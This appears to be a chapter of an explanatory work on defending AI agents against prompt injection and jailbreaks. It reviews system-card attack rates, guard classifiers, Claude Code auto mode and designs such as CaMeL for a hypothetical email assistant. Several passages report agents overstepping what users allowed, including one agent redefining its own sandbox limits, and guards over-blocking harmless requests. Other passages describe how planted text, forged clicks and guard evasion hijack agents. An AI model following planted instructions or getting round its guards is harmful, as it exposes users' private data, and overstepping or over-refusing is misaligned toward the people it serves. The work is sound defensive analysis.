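At the start of 2026, such results depended heavily on the setting. The website Superalign reports figures from Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.6, where Shade, Gray Swan's automated attacker, had 200 tries in each case. Shade never succeeded in a constrained coding setting, where the model worked with terminal tools. Against an agent that used a graphical screen, it succeeded on 17.8% of first tries and reached 78.6% of its goals within 200 tries.

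The July card covers coding, screen use and web browsing. Shade had 200 tries at each of 40 coding scenarios, which it had already practised on against older models, and 200 at each of 14 screen-use scenarios. In the browser test, professional attackers had 10 tries in each of 129 web environments that were not used in the models' training, and a program checked whether each attack worked. The table shows the number of scenarios in which at least one try succeeded when the models used extended reasoning.

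| Model | Coding (40 scenarios, 200 tries) | Screen use (14 scenarios, 200 tries) | Browser (129 scenarios, 10 tries) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 23 | 7 | 81 |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 8 | 4 | 71 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 7 | 4 | 9 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 13 | 1 | 11 |

Opus 5 does much better than Opus 4.8 in every column. In the screen test, about 15 of 2,800 tries succeeded against Opus 5, all in the same scenario. The test attackers also had advantages over real ones. Anthropic points out that real attackers usually can't see the system they are attacking, and that repeated tries make detection more likely.

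Some of the improvement in coding may come from the test itself, because Shade had been trained against older models and its attacks may have suited them better than newer ones. The card also has no results from a public bug bounty, in which people attack Opus 5 directly for rewards, because Anthropic had not yet opened it.

The models rank differently from column to column. Mythos 5 came second on the Gray Swan benchmark, but attackers succeeded against it in more than half of the browser scenarios. Sonnet 5 had the highest rate of successful attacks among the Claude models on the benchmark, but the best result in the browser. The rankings seem to differ because training covered some situations better than others. If each model had a single, general level of resistance, the rankings should be roughly similar. A firm therefore can't infer from a low rate on one test that its own email assistant,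 with its own tools and instructions, will do as well.

Extended reasoning had no consistent effect either. With it, attacks on Opus 4.8 succeeded in fewer coding scenarios (23 instead of 38) but more browser scenarios (81 instead of 60). Attacks on Opus 5 succeeded in 13 coding scenarios with reasoning and 8 without.

### Later models

Anthropic released Opus 5.5 in September, and *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026) describes it as more resistant to prompt injection than Opus 5. According to the model's *System Card* (2026), it matched or beat Opus 5 on every injection test Anthropic reports. But the card also reports that it is more likely than previous models to follow some malicious instructions, so its better injection scores didn't mean it had become warier of malicious instructions in general.

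A commentary on another system card, *Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1*, reports that resistance to planted instructions had improved again, but that one relative weakness of Mythos 5.1 was accepting claims of authorisation it could not verify. The forged permissions in Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian's experiment exploited much the same weakness.

Anthropic published *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) in November. The Chinese news site 凤凰网 reports in *Claude新旗舰刚发，95万字绝密提示词被扒光了* (2026) that a little over two hours after Fable 5.2 went online, a well-known jailbreaker called Pliny had obtained the model's complete system prompt and tool definitions from Anthropic's coding product. The file contained 953,659 characters. Anthropic had itself published a version of 31,881 characters, and extracting a prompt is much less serious than obtaining instructions for a weapon. Still,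 even with the newest model, a firm shouldn't put anything in a system prompt that it needs to keep secret.

### Resistance to jailbreaks

Models working alone seem to hold up less well against their own users than against planted text. Opus 5 complied with some openly malicious requests. Anthropic gave it 61 such requests in a coding setting, for instance to help write malicious software, and ran each one ten times without additional safeguards. It refused 89.00% of the time, and 93.75% of the time on 112 harmful tasks that involved operating a computer. It refused every harmful request on only some subjects, such as elections, where the test set had 300 requests.

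These rates measure refusal of plain requests, not resistance to jailbreaks, so the 11% failure rate in coding isn't directly comparable to the 0.2% on Gray Swan's benchmark. But a user who can get help by simply asking doesn't need a jailbreak. Of the models compared in its card, Opus 5.5 refused malicious requests in these agent settings least often and helped with legitimate security work most often.

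The two results for Opus 5.5 suggest why jailbreaks are the harder problem. A model can often resist an injection by ignoring all instructions that arrive through a tool, but it can't ignore its user's instructions. It has to do nearly everything the user asks while picking out the few harmful requests, and a request to probe a network for weaknesses may look the same whether it comes from a defender or an attacker. A model trained to refuse more of these requests will also refuse more honest users.

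Most of the evidence about deliberate jailbreaks of the newest models comes from products that are also protected by separate classifiers. Anthropic found no critical-severity jailbreak of Opus 5.5's protections against cyber misuse, but it had temporarily set its classifiers to block more than usual. A researcher claimed to have jailbroken Fable 5, but Anthropic disputed this. According to SecurityWeek, the company said that some of the outputs had not come from Fable 5 and that the others contained only general information that was already public.

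### What a zero proves

In the browser test, no attack on Opus 5 succeeded in any of the 129 scenarios when Anthropic's strongest safeguards were on. Attacks on the model alone succeeded in 11 scenarios, so the result reflects the model and the safeguards together. As with any test that records no successful attacks, this result doesn't show that the true success rate is zero.

Let p be the true share of scenarios in which an attacker succeeds within ten tries. If the 129 scenarios are a random sample, the chance of seeing no success in any of them is (1 − p)¹²⁹. The largest p that still leaves a 5% chance of this solves

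(1 − p)¹²⁹ = 0.05

which gives p ≈ 2.3%. Statisticians call this a 95% upper bound. A quick approximation is 3 divided by the number of scenarios. The test therefore can't rule out that attackers would succeed in about one scenario in 44. To bring the bound down to one in a million, Anthropic would need about three million scenarios without a success. For Opus 5 on its own, 11 successes in 129 give an estimate of 8.5%, with a range of roughly 5% to 15%.

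Even that bound holds only if future attacks resemble a random sample from the same source as the test, and an adaptive attacker doesn't choose attacks at random. Suppose there are 1,000 equally common kinds of hostile email, and the email assistant always fails on one kind and never on the others. A random sample of 129 emails would miss the bad kind about 88% of the time, and the firm would record no failures. The true average failure rate is 0.1%, well within the bound. But an attacker who finds the bad kind will send only that kind and succeed every time.

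Earlier findings of no successful attacks did not hold up under stronger tests. On screen tasks, attacks on Opus 4.5 began to succeed when Gray Swan supplied a stronger attacker. In coding, no attacks succeeded against Opus 4.6, but a few months later they succeeded against Opus 4.8 in 23 of 40 scenarios, or 38 when it ran without reasoning. Opus 4.8 may have been weaker than its predecessor in some respects, but a better attacker and different scenarios seem more likely to explain so large a change.

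A test in which no attack succeeds still suggests that common current attacks rarely work and that an attacker would probably have to find a new one. For a firm whose assistant mostly faces careless attackers who copy old attacks, that resistance could prevent nearly all the harm.

### Impossible in general, or nearly solved

In December 2025, OpenAI said that prompt injection might never be fully solved for browser agents. Seven months later, The Decoder cited that statement in its report on the result for Opus 5, under a headline suggesting that Anthropic might have solved the problem for browsers. ClawSouls' blog post *The most exciting line was buried in a system card* quotes Boris Cherny of Anthropic making much the same case, that a well-trained model with several defences around it brings the success rate of attacks down to "~0".

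Schneier read the same card differently. He wrote on July 31 that preventing prompt injection is "impossible in the general case", but that people are getting much better at blocking it in specific cases. A reader objected in the comments that other architectures might separate trusted from untrusted text, and that the paper behind the first claim is about jailbreaks and doesn't prove that injection is fundamentally unpreventable. No published theorem does, so Schneier would have had better support for the weaker claim that nobody knows how to guarantee prevention.

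Much of the disagreement is about what "solved" should mean. Banks don't stop every fraud, but they manage well enough because they can reverse many payments and absorb the remaining losses. By that standard, a model that fails against one planted attack in 500 may be good enough for an assistant whose mistakes do little harm. That standard is poor for an assistant that can send a confidential lease to a stranger, because nobody can take the lease back and the attacker can reuse any attack that works.

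Products can also fail in ways that a benchmark doesn't anticipate. VentureBeat describes how the security firm PromptArmor tested Claude Cowork, Anthropic's agent for office work, by hiding an injection in a file that looked like a harmless document of instructions. The injection made the agent send out private data, first with a smaller Claude model and then with Opus 4.5, the model that had resisted best in the hidden-attack competition. Opus 5 is much harder to fool, and the same attack might well fail against it. But the result that inspired talk of a solution came from Opus 5 with added defences. The Decoder notes that without them, 3.7% of browser attacks on Opus 5 succeeded, compared with 0.93% for Sonnet 5, a less capable model.

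## Whether a second model can guard the first

The added defences in these tests include guard models. A firm with an email assistant could have a guard read each incoming email and withhold those that look like attacks, or check the assistant's summary before the user gets it. The guard could also check each message the assistant proposes to send and stop any that the user doesn't seem to have asked for.

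Willison (2022) called using a second model to guard the first fundamentally flawed in *You can't solve AI security problems with more AI*. A guard that reads the attacker's text is open to the same manipulation as the model it protects. Willison's favourite example was a message with one instruction for the main model and another telling the injection detector to report that nothing was wrong. Nobody can know that such a guard is completely reliable, though Willison acknowledged that a defence that works 95% of the time may be good enough for some applications.

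The usual reply is that an attacker must now beat two systems with the same text. An email forceful enough to sway the assistant may alert the guard, and toning it down to avoid detection may make it ineffective. The guard helps less the more often both systems fail on the same attacks.

### When two models fail together

The chance that an attack gets through is

P(model fails) × P(guard misses, given that the model fails)

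Suppose the model fails on 2% of attacks and the guard misses 5%. If the failures are independent, 0.1% of attacks get past both. But if the guard misses every attack that beats the model, 2% still get through, and the guard adds nothing even though it catches 95% of all attacks. A correlation of 0.1 between the two kinds of failure raises the share of attacks that get past both from 0.1% to about 0.4%.

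Both models can fail on the same attacks even if they share no particular flaw, because some attacks are better than others. Suppose 90% of attacks are crude and neither model ever fails on them. On the skilful 10%, the first model fails 20% of the time and the guard misses half. Across all attacks, the failure rates are still 2% for the first model and 5% for the guard. Even if the failures are independent within the skilful group, 1% of all attacks get past both models, ten times the 0.1% that would get through if the failures were independent across all attacks.

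An attacker who knows this will send only skilful attacks. The model then fails on 20% of them, the guard fails on 50%, and 10% of attacks succeed. The attacker can raise both failure rates further by searching for the one email that does best against the pair. The automated attacks by Nasr and colleagues worked this way and usually got past each of the four guard models they faced.

An attacker can also find a working attack more easily if they can tell which system stopped each attempt. Suppose attempts get past one system 2% of the time and the other 5% of the time, independently. An attacker who can't tell which system stopped them would need about 1,000 attempts on average to get past both. One who could work on each system separately would need about 50 for the first and 20 for the second, provided the two solutions still worked when combined.

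### False alarms and delay

Willison compared guards to early web forums that tried to stop attacks by deleting anything that looked like an HTML tag, which made them useless for discussing HTML. An injection filter could likewise block a request to translate an article about prompt injection.

When attacks are rare, even a guard with a low false-alarm rate can raise mostly false alarms. If one email in 10,000 is hostile, and the guard catches 95% of those but also flags 0.4% of ordinary mail, then a million emails will produce 95 correct alarms and about 4,000 false ones. Someone has to review the flagged emails, or the firm loses the legitimate ones. The guard also needs computing power, and the assistant may have to wait for its result before acting.

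### Constitutional Classifiers

Anthropic has published some of the best evidence for guards, mostly about jailbreaks. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Constitutional Classifiers*, began with a "constitution", a plain-language list of what a model may and may not help with. It allows recipes for mustard but not for mustard gas. A language model used the list to write example requests and answers, and the researchers added translations and versions in the style of known jailbreaks. They trained two guards on these examples. One reads the request. The other reads the answer as the model writes it, estimates after each token whether the full answer will be harmful, and can cut it off.

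The guards were meant to stop universal jailbreaks, single methods that get detailed answers to nearly every question on a forbidden subject. In the first test, 183 active participants spent over 3,000 hours trying to make a guarded Claude 3.5 Sonnet answer ten questions about weapons of mass destruction. Nobody found one method that got answers to all ten, even counting answers with only half the detail an unrestricted model would give. But this prototype refused about 44% of traffic on Anthropic's public chat service, which made it impractical.

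On a sample of the participants' prompts, a model without safety training gave harmful answers about 16% of the time. Safety training lowered that to 14%, adding the guard on requests lowered it to 2%, and using both guards lowered it to 0.5%. The guards reduced harmful answers far more than the model's learned refusals did, although these were unusual prompts, which people had often reworded to look innocent.

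A more practical version raised refusals of ordinary traffic by 0.38 percentage points and computing costs by 23.7%. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), a blog post about the same work, reports that this version cut the success rate of 10,000 machine-written jailbreaks from 86% to 4.4%. Anthropic then invited the public to attack a guarded model for a week. The model withstood attacks for five days. By the end of the week, 339 people had spent about 3,700 hours on it, and four had obtained answers to all eight questions, one of them with a universal jailbreak.

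Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, traced the remaining weaknesses partly to the division of labour. Each guard read only one side of the conversation, so an attacker could spread the harmful content across both or disguise the answer in a way that made sense only beside the request. The new version reads both sides together. It also uses a probe, a simple formula applied to the protected model's internal vectors:

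score = σ(w · v + b)

Here v is the list of numbers inside the model at a given token, and w and b are values learned in training. The model already computes v, so the probe adds almost no computation. The probe scores all traffic and sends the most suspicious 5.5% to a separate classifier. The system then combines the two scores.

On about 7,000 recorded attack conversations, the probe's scores agreed less with a separate classifier's scores than two separate classifiers' scores agreed with each other. The probe and a classifier together also stopped more attacks than the two classifiers did. Guards that work from different information are therefore less likely to fail together. But a probe works only if the protected model represents the harm internally, and Chua and colleagues found that some disguises weaken that signal, at least in small models.

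Testers spent an estimated 1,736 hours and made about 198,000 attempts to break the new system. They found no universal jailbreak and one serious break, defined as a method that gets useful answers to more than five of the eight questions. In a month-long trial on real traffic, the system flagged 0.05% of requests. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports that the system adds about 1% more computation.

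Cunningham and colleagues also retested the older design, where testers found 13 serious breaks in 695,000 attempts. At that rate, 198,000 attempts would yield about four, and one or none would occur by chance about 12% of the time. So the new system is probably harder to break, but the test doesn't prove it. Experts outside the reward programme did find universal jailbreaks for an intermediate version, with substantial effort and automated tools. In February 2026, the British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) announced a fully automated method that succeeded against Constitutional Classifiers and GPT-5's input classifier.

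Anthropic also relies on classifiers to protect its 2026 models. Bansal reports in *Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 Ships Tiered Cyber Safeguards* that Fable 5 hands flagged requests to a weaker model, and that more than 1,000 hours of outside testing produced no universal jailbreak. ThreatCluster, a security website, reports that Amazon researchers later found a way around the safeguards. Anthropic reportedly added a classifier that blocks over 99% of attempts to use it, but that figure covers a method Anthropic already knew about.

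False alarms remain a problem. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) describes an August update that cut the number of biology questions sent to the weaker model by about 85%, which suggests that the guard had been catching many harmless ones. In cybersecurity, Anthropic expected to keep blocking some legitimate work, because a security test differs from an attack in who is doing it and with whose permission. A guard that reads only the text can't check either of these any better than the model it guards.

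### The browser agent

According to Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.8, safeguards reduced the success rate of prompt injection attacks on the browser agent from 31.5% to 0.5%. These are shares of individual attempts in the test with 129 web environments, counting only planted texts that the model viewed. The share of environments with at least one successful attack fell from 62.8% to 3.9%.

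The card gives the same comparison for three other models, all with extended reasoning. The last column divides the second rate by the first, as a rough estimate of how often an attack that beats the model also gets past the safeguards.

| Model | Attempts that succeed, no safeguards | With safeguards | Share remaining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 31.5% | 0.5% | 2% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 40.0% | 4.2% | 11% |
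| Claude Mythos Preview | 5.9% | 2.4% | 41% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 50.7% | 23.6% | 47% |

Mythos Preview was the hardest of the four models to fool, yet two-fifths of the attacks that fooled it apparently got past the safeguards too. Perhaps attacks good enough to beat a strong model are also harder to detect. This can't be confirmed from the comparison, because the safeguards include probes of each model's own internal vectors and therefore differ between models. Attackers had also developed their texts against Opus 4.7, so the 0.5% for Opus 4.8 might be higher with texts written for that model.

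Safeguards helped less against attackers who could try repeatedly. In coding tasks, they cut the success rate of a single try against Opus 4.8 by 70%, from 7.03% to 2.09%. But when the attacker had 200 tries per scenario, the number of scenarios broken fell only from 23 to 15 out of 40. On tasks where the model operated a computer through its screen, attackers broke 7 of 14 scenarios without safeguards and 8 with them. Anthropic attributes the extra scenario to a single success in 200 tries, so the safeguards probably made little difference there.

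A firm that builds its own email assistant may not get this protection. VentureBeat points out that the 0.5% figure applies to Anthropic's own browser products, and that customers who rent the bare model get it without the safeguards.

### Auto mode

Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, can run commands on a user's computer. It used to ask permission for most of them, and users approved 93% of the requests. In auto mode, a guard model decides instead. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* explains that this guard receives only the user's messages and the agent's proposed actions. The software removes the agent's explanations and the web pages and files it has read. An attacker therefore can't use planted text to address the guard directly, which deals with Willison's example from 2022.

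The same design would suit the email assistant. If the user asked only what came in this morning and the assistant proposed sending the lease to an unknown address, a guard could flag this without reading any email. But if the user had written "do what Lee asks", the guard couldn't tell whether Lee had asked for the lease.

The guard works in two stages. A quick first check blocked 8.5% of harmless actions. Adding a slower check with written reasoning cut that to 0.4%. But on 52 real cases where the agent had overstepped, the added check raised the share of dangerous actions the guard missed from 6.6% to 17%. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the guard identified the danger but wrongly treated something the user had said as consent.

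Anthropic made auto mode the default for many users in August 2026 and argued that it was safer than asking people. *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes a study in which 1,053 paid testers each received one clearly dangerous request among ordinary ones. The testers stopped 13.6% of the dangerous requests, and auto mode stopped 89%. The testers weren't working on their own projects and may have been less careful than usual, but the gap is very large.

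In the study, even a human and a model also tended to overlook the same commands. By the published counts, people stopped 14.6% of the commands that auto mode blocked, but only 5.2% (6 of 116) of those it missed.

In an outside evaluation that Anthropic commissioned, none of 720 injection attempts succeeded against any of three Claude models in auto mode. This is weak evidence that the guard works, because only 0.09% of attempts had succeeded with auto mode and other safeguards off. The effect of a guard was clearer with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Attacks succeeded 19.03% of the time when it ran with full access and 5.83% of the time under OpenAI's comparable review mode.

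Later that month, the security researcher Johann Rehberger reported that he could defeat auto mode with Opus 5 in up to 80% of tries, according to The Next Web's *A researcher hijacked Claude Code*. He tested three variants five times each, so the rate is very uncertain. Anthropic told him that auto mode was working as designed and was, in his paraphrase, "a convenience feature backed by a best-effort classifier, not a security guarantee".

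The two August results are compatible because the commissioned test used attacks that other people had optimised against an older model, while Rehberger built his for the product he was attacking. Willison (2026), in *Breaking Claude Code Opus 5 Auto Mode*, accepted a reader's point that Rehberger's attack wasn't a classic prompt injection, since the model never mistook planted text for an instruction. He also noted that in a few runs Claude detected the compromise and tried to stop the harmful program, but auto mode blocked the attempt, so a false alarm can interfere with a defence as well as waste time.

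Guards from different companies can still fail together. The AI Now Institute demonstrated another attack that worked against both Claude Code's auto mode and OpenAI's equivalent.

### What a guard adds

A guard forces an attacker to make more attempts and makes those attempts easier to detect. If the model and the guard fail independently at the rates used earlier, an attacker needs about 1,000 attempts on average for one success, and the guard flags about 950 of them. In its 2025 post, Anthropic noted that it could investigate users who repeatedly set off its classifiers and then update the classifiers. It did neither during the public challenge. A firm whose assistant receives hostile email can likewise collect the flagged messages and check them for new tricks.

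A second model protects the first less well when the attacker can test attacks against both, as anyone with a Claude Code account can. Any alerts during those tests appear on the attacker's own computer, so they don't warn the target.

Adding a second model as a guard doesn't change what the firm can know about the worst case. Suppose f(x) is again the chance that the assistant tries to forward the lease after reading email x, and g(x) is the chance that the guard then allows it. The chance of a breach is f(x) · g(x). Both models learned from examples, so the firm has no more assurance about this product on untried emails than it had about f(x) alone. Anthropic says that auto mode "does not eliminate risk" because it relies on classifiers, and still recommends that people review high-stakes changes themselves. If the guard were instead ordinary code that blocked any recipient missing from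 the contact list, g(x) would be zero whenever the recipient was a stranger, whatever the email contained.

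## Enforcing rules outside the model

A recipient check in ordinary code stops the email assistant from writing to a stranger, however strongly an email influences the model. Designers who add such a check treat the model as an untrusted component, which means they assume it may do whatever an attacker wants. They don't have to estimate how often planted text will mislead the model, because security then depends on how much the surrounding software lets a misled model do.

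If the software carries out the model's proposed action only when the rule permits it, then every action the software carries out is permitted, whatever email the model has read. This holds for any model, including one that an attacker controls completely, because the argument assumes nothing about how the model chooses its actions.

### The reference monitor

The idea is older than language models. In the early 1970s the US Air Force wanted people with different security clearances, and some with none, to share the same computers. Operating systems of the time gave some protection against accidents but almost none against a user who deliberately wrote a program to get around the controls. Anderson (1972), in *Computer Security Technology Planning Study*, proposed a reference monitor, a mechanism that checks every attempt by a running program to reach data, devices or other programs against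 what that program's user may do. (This is James P. Anderson, not the co-author of *Programming Satan's Computer*.) He set three conditions:

- Nobody can tamper with the monitor.
- The system consults it on every access.
- It is small enough for people to analyse and test until they are sure it is correct.

The last condition explains why the monitor should be separate from everything else. Operating systems at the time had more than 100,000 instructions, and Anderson thought it virtually impossible to validate one that large. A language model has billions of parameters, and nobody can find a rule by reading them. Code that compares an address with a contact list takes only a few lines, so it is short enough to validate.

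A rule written in a prompt meets none of the three conditions. The text of an email can weaken its effect, no separate step consults it before the assistant acts, and nobody can analyse the model that applies it. *From Prompt Injection to Web Exploitation* (2026) tested such rules, including one that told a model to refuse any web address missing from a list. The rules held against four direct attacks on every model in the study. The researchers still advise treating them as a guardrail and not as the security boundary, because models from different vendors apply the same instruction with different reliability. Ordinary code that checked addresses against the same list would work identically with all of them.

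Ordinary code can also fail Anderson's conditions. Suppose the email assistant can create calendar events as well as send mail. An invitation with the text of the lease in its description would reach a stranger without passing the recipient check, so the firm has to check every tool that can send anything out. Sandbox limits are not always tamper-proof either. *Prompt Injection Remains Unsolved, OWASP Researcher Warns* (Poireault, 2026) reports a talk in which security researcher Ariel Fogel described cases where an agent's own output redefined the limits of the sandbox meant to contain it.

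The code may also be wrong. *AI agent security* (Constantin, 2026) describes a flaw that the firm Manifold Security found in Claude for Chrome, Anthropic's browser assistant. The assistant started any of nine built-in tasks when it detected a click, but its code never checked that the click came from the user. Another browser extension could forge a click with six lines of code and have the assistant read the user's email. Training the model to resist injection would not have helped, because the model received what looked like a genuine request.

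*Alignment Contracts for Agentic Security Systems* (2026) proves that a reference monitor upholds its written rules whatever actions the model proposes. The proof assumes that every effect passes through the monitor and that the monitor identifies each effect correctly. The calendar example would violate the first assumption. The impossibility theorem of Pant and colleagues does not apply to checks of this kind.

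### How much authority to give a model

If a model can call tools, the worst outcome of a prompt injection is whatever an attacker could do with direct access to those tools. David C therefore advises designers to focus more on deterministic safeguards that limit the system's actions than on keeping hostile text away from the model. He also repeats a rule from an online discussion between Willison and Baibhav Bista that a model's privileges should drop to those of any party whose text it processes.

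A stranger can email the user but cannot read the inbox or send mail in the user's name. Under this rule, a model with the stranger's email in its input cannot do those things either. It can still write a summary, as long as only the user sees it.

This is a strict version of least privilege, the long-standing principle that each part of a system should have only the permissions its job requires. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026) recommends giving an agent only the tools it needs for the current task and adding previews, confirmation and rollback to sensitive tools.

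Meta has proposed a looser "rule of two". Unless a person approves its actions, an agent should have at most two of these three properties: access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and the ability to communicate externally. The email assistant has all three. Fogel, in Poireault's report, calls the rule helpful but incomplete, since researchers have shown attacks that need only two. For example, an assistant that cannot send anything could still delete an important message. He also warns that lists of approved commands have made some attacks easier, because the attacker needed only commands already on the list.

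Blocked actions are also useful evidence. David C recommends logging failed tool calls, since an attacker will probably need several attempts to refine an attack. An assistant that tries to send the lease to a stranger has probably misread something or followed a planted instruction, and the firm can look for the email that caused the attempt while the lease is still safe.

### CaMeL

Dropping privileges is awkward when a task requires both reading and acting. Suppose the user writes: "Send Lee the signed lease. His new address is in his last email." The assistant has to read the email to find the address and then send the lease.

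In 2023 Willison proposed dividing such work between two models. A privileged model has the tools and sees only the user's request. A quarantined model reads untrusted text but has no tools. The privileged model refers to the quarantined model's answers by name, as in "send the document to address-1", and never sees their contents. Other researchers found a flaw in this plan, which Willison (2025) explains in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*. Text planted in an email can make the quarantined model return the attacker's address, and the privileged model will then send the document to that address.

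The researchers who found the flaw, Debenedetti and colleagues, published a design called CaMeL in 2025 that addresses it. It handles a request as follows:

1. The user's request goes to the privileged model, which sees no emails or files. It writes a short program in a restricted form of the language Python.
2. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program. Only the program determines which tools run and in what order.
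3. When a step involves reading untrusted text, the interpreter gives the text to the quarantined model and stores the answer in a variable.
4. The interpreter tags every value with where it came from and who may read it. A value derived from an untrusted email counts as untrusted too.
5. Before each tool call, the interpreter compares the tags with a written policy. It then allows the call, blocks it or asks the user.

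For the request about the lease, the program might look like this:

```
email = get_last_email(sender="Lee Marsh")
address = ask_quarantined("What is Lee's new address?", email)
lease = find_file("signed lease")
send_email(to=address, attachment=lease)
```

The policy could always let the program read mail but let it send mail only to a trusted address. Because the address came from an email, the interpreter treats it as untrusted by default. If it isn't in the contact list, the interpreter asks the user before sending anything.

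Hardy's remedy for the confused deputy requires separate passages of code. The program that the model writes has them, so the interpreter can apply a different rule to each line.

### Six design patterns

CaMeL is the most flexible of the six designs in *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues, 2025). All six are meant to make it impossible for untrusted text to trigger a consequential action after an agent has read it. The researchers doubt that general-purpose agents built on current language models can offer reliable guarantees, so each design gives up some flexibility.

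| Pattern | How it works | What an attacker's text can still do |
|---|---|---|
| Action selector | The model picks from a fixed list of actions and never sees their results | Nothing, if it arrives in those results |
| Plan then execute | The model commits to a list of tool calls before it reads any data | Change what goes into the calls, such as the body of an email |
| Map-reduce | A separate model reads each document and may return only a restricted answer, such as yes or no | Get its own document wrongly sorted |
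| Dual LLM | The model with tools never reads untrusted text and handles answers about it by name | Corrupt those answers |
| Code then execute | The model writes a program, which then runs on the untrusted data | Corrupt values in the program, within any policy on their use |
| Context minimisation | The software removes the user's request before the model writes its reply | Affect the step that came before, such as a database search |

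Context minimisation mainly protects against hostile users. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues give the example of a customer who asks a car dealer's chatbot for a quote and adds text meant to get a large discount. The software turns the request into a search for current offers and deletes the customer's words before the model writes an answer from the search results.

### The email assistant, request by request

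Suppose the firm rebuilds its email assistant along the lines of CaMeL, and the user asks what came in this morning. The program fetches the new emails, has the quarantined model summarise them and shows the result. No line of the program sends mail, so an attacker can write an email that pleads for the lease, impersonates the user, redefines what a summary is or uses a rare language, and still not get the lease. Even if the attacker completely controls the quarantined model, it can only return text.

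If the mail software loads images automatically, a summary could contain an image whose web address includes private information, and loading the image would send that information to the attacker's server. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues list this among the known ways to steal data from chatbots. Showing the summary as plain text, without clickable links, prevents this attack.

The attacker can still falsify the summary. A planted instruction could make the quarantined model leave out an urgent deadline, or report that the landlord has new bank details. A user who believes this may pay the wrong person, without any tool call by the assistant. Narisetty, Kore and colleagues (2026) point out in *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* that CaMeL's designers explicitly excluded such harms from their goals. Giving each email its own quarantined model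 would prevent one sender from altering the summary of another's message, but a sender could still lie in their own.

Next, the user asks the assistant to send the lease to Lee's new address. If an attacker has taken over Lee's account, the attacker's text can't get the lease sent to a stranger without the user's approval. But it might make the quarantined model return a different contact's address, which the policy above would allow. If the email also determined which file to send, the attacker could make the program attach a bank statement. A stricter policy could use the tags that record who may read each file, if somebody has set them correctly.

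User approval is a weak last step. Willison notes that people who constantly have to approve actions may start agreeing to everything, and that even Troy Hunt, a well-known security researcher, fell for a phishing email when he was tired from a flight. Careful users can also miss things. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues describe how a manipulated draft could carry private information in characters that don't appear on the screen.

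Finally, the user writes, "Do whatever Lee asks in his last email." No model can plan this without reading the email. *AutoDojo* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026) calls such requests action-open because the user leaves the choice of action to outside text. In its tests on an undefended GPT-4o mini, a standard attack succeeded in 87.5% of action-open cases, compared with 63.9% and 43.3% for two kinds of more specific request. The rebuilt assistant could show the user Lee's requests and ask which to carry out, which is safer but saves less work. Narisetty and colleagues regard tasks like this as the deepest open problem for such designs, because nobody has a principled account of which of these tasks can be made secure.

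Information can also leak indirectly. CaMeL's designers demonstrated two leaks in their own system, one of which used errors that the attacker triggered. For example, if a program stops with an error only when a private file contains a certain word, anyone who sees it stop learns that the file contains that word.

### What the designs cost

AgentDojo, a widely used benchmark, has 97 tasks in simulated applications such as email and banking, and 629 pairings of a task with an attack. According to Narisetty and colleagues, CaMeL completed 77% of the tasks under attack with OpenAI's o3, compared with 84% for the same model without a defence. No injection of the kinds CaMeL covers succeeded. CaMeL used about 2.8 times as many input tokens and 2.7 times as many output tokens.

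The loss was only seven percentage points here, but its size depends heavily on the tasks. Li, Wen and colleagues (2026) found in *AgentDyn* that only 6 of AgentDojo's 97 tasks require an agent to change its plan after seeing new information. They wrote 60 tasks that all require this. Each also contains a helpful instruction from a third party, such as a notice on a checkout page to log in first, so an agent that ignores every outside instruction will fail. These are their results with GPT-4o, except for Meta-SecAlign, which is a separate model.

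| Defence | Tasks completed without an attack | Attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| None | 53.3% | 37.8% |
| CaMeL | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Progent (rules on tool calls, updated during the task) | 6.7% | 1.7% |
| DRIFT (a plan that a second model can relax) | 30.0% | 0.8% |
| Meta-SecAlign (training only) | 55.0% | 9.0% |

CaMeL completed no tasks with any of the four models in the main comparison. Li and colleagues conclude that safety training could be a more pragmatic defence than limits on the system. The table supports this conclusion for usefulness, but much less for security, because they used a single fixed attack. The adaptive attacks by Nasr and colleagues nearly always beat Meta-SecAlign.

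Researchers also disagree about what people want from agents. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues think that an email assistant's choice of actions should very rarely depend on untrusted text, so planning in advance would sacrifice little usefulness for most requests. Li and colleagues think that real tasks often do depend on such text. A firm could settle this for its own assistant by reading a few hundred requests and counting how many the assistant could plan without opening an email.

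Ma and colleagues tested ten defences against an adaptive attacker, who had only six rounds to improve the attack on each target. On GPT-4o mini, the guard model PIGuard stopped every fixed attack but let through 28.0% of the adapted ones. CaMeL was the most effective defence overall, but it also reduced usefulness the most on four of the five models. Rewording an attack doesn't help against a system that tracks where data came from, as long as its policy is right. Adaptation helped more against defences such as DRIFT, which let a model make some of the decisions while the agent runs.

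A smaller experiment by Narisetty and colleagues had a similar result. They ran Progent with a weak open model and adapted an attack to target the step where a language model writes Progent's rules. The standard attack succeeded 25.8% of the time without Progent and 4.2% with it. The adapted attack did no better, at 2.6%, though the researchers caution that it may just have been weak. Progent also reduced the share of tasks completed under attack from 45.2% to 27.1%. The researchers work for a company that builds defences of this type.

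Planning is harder for agents that operate a computer through its screen, because the privileged model, which writes the plan, has no access to the screen. In *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too*, Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues (2026) had this model write one long program with branches for what might appear, such as a cookie notice or a failed click. The programs averaged about 40 branches, compared with fewer than 4 for AgentDojo tasks. Of 109 tasks that Claude Sonnet 4.5 had completed without the restriction, the restricted system completed 31 on the first attempt and 62 within five attempts.

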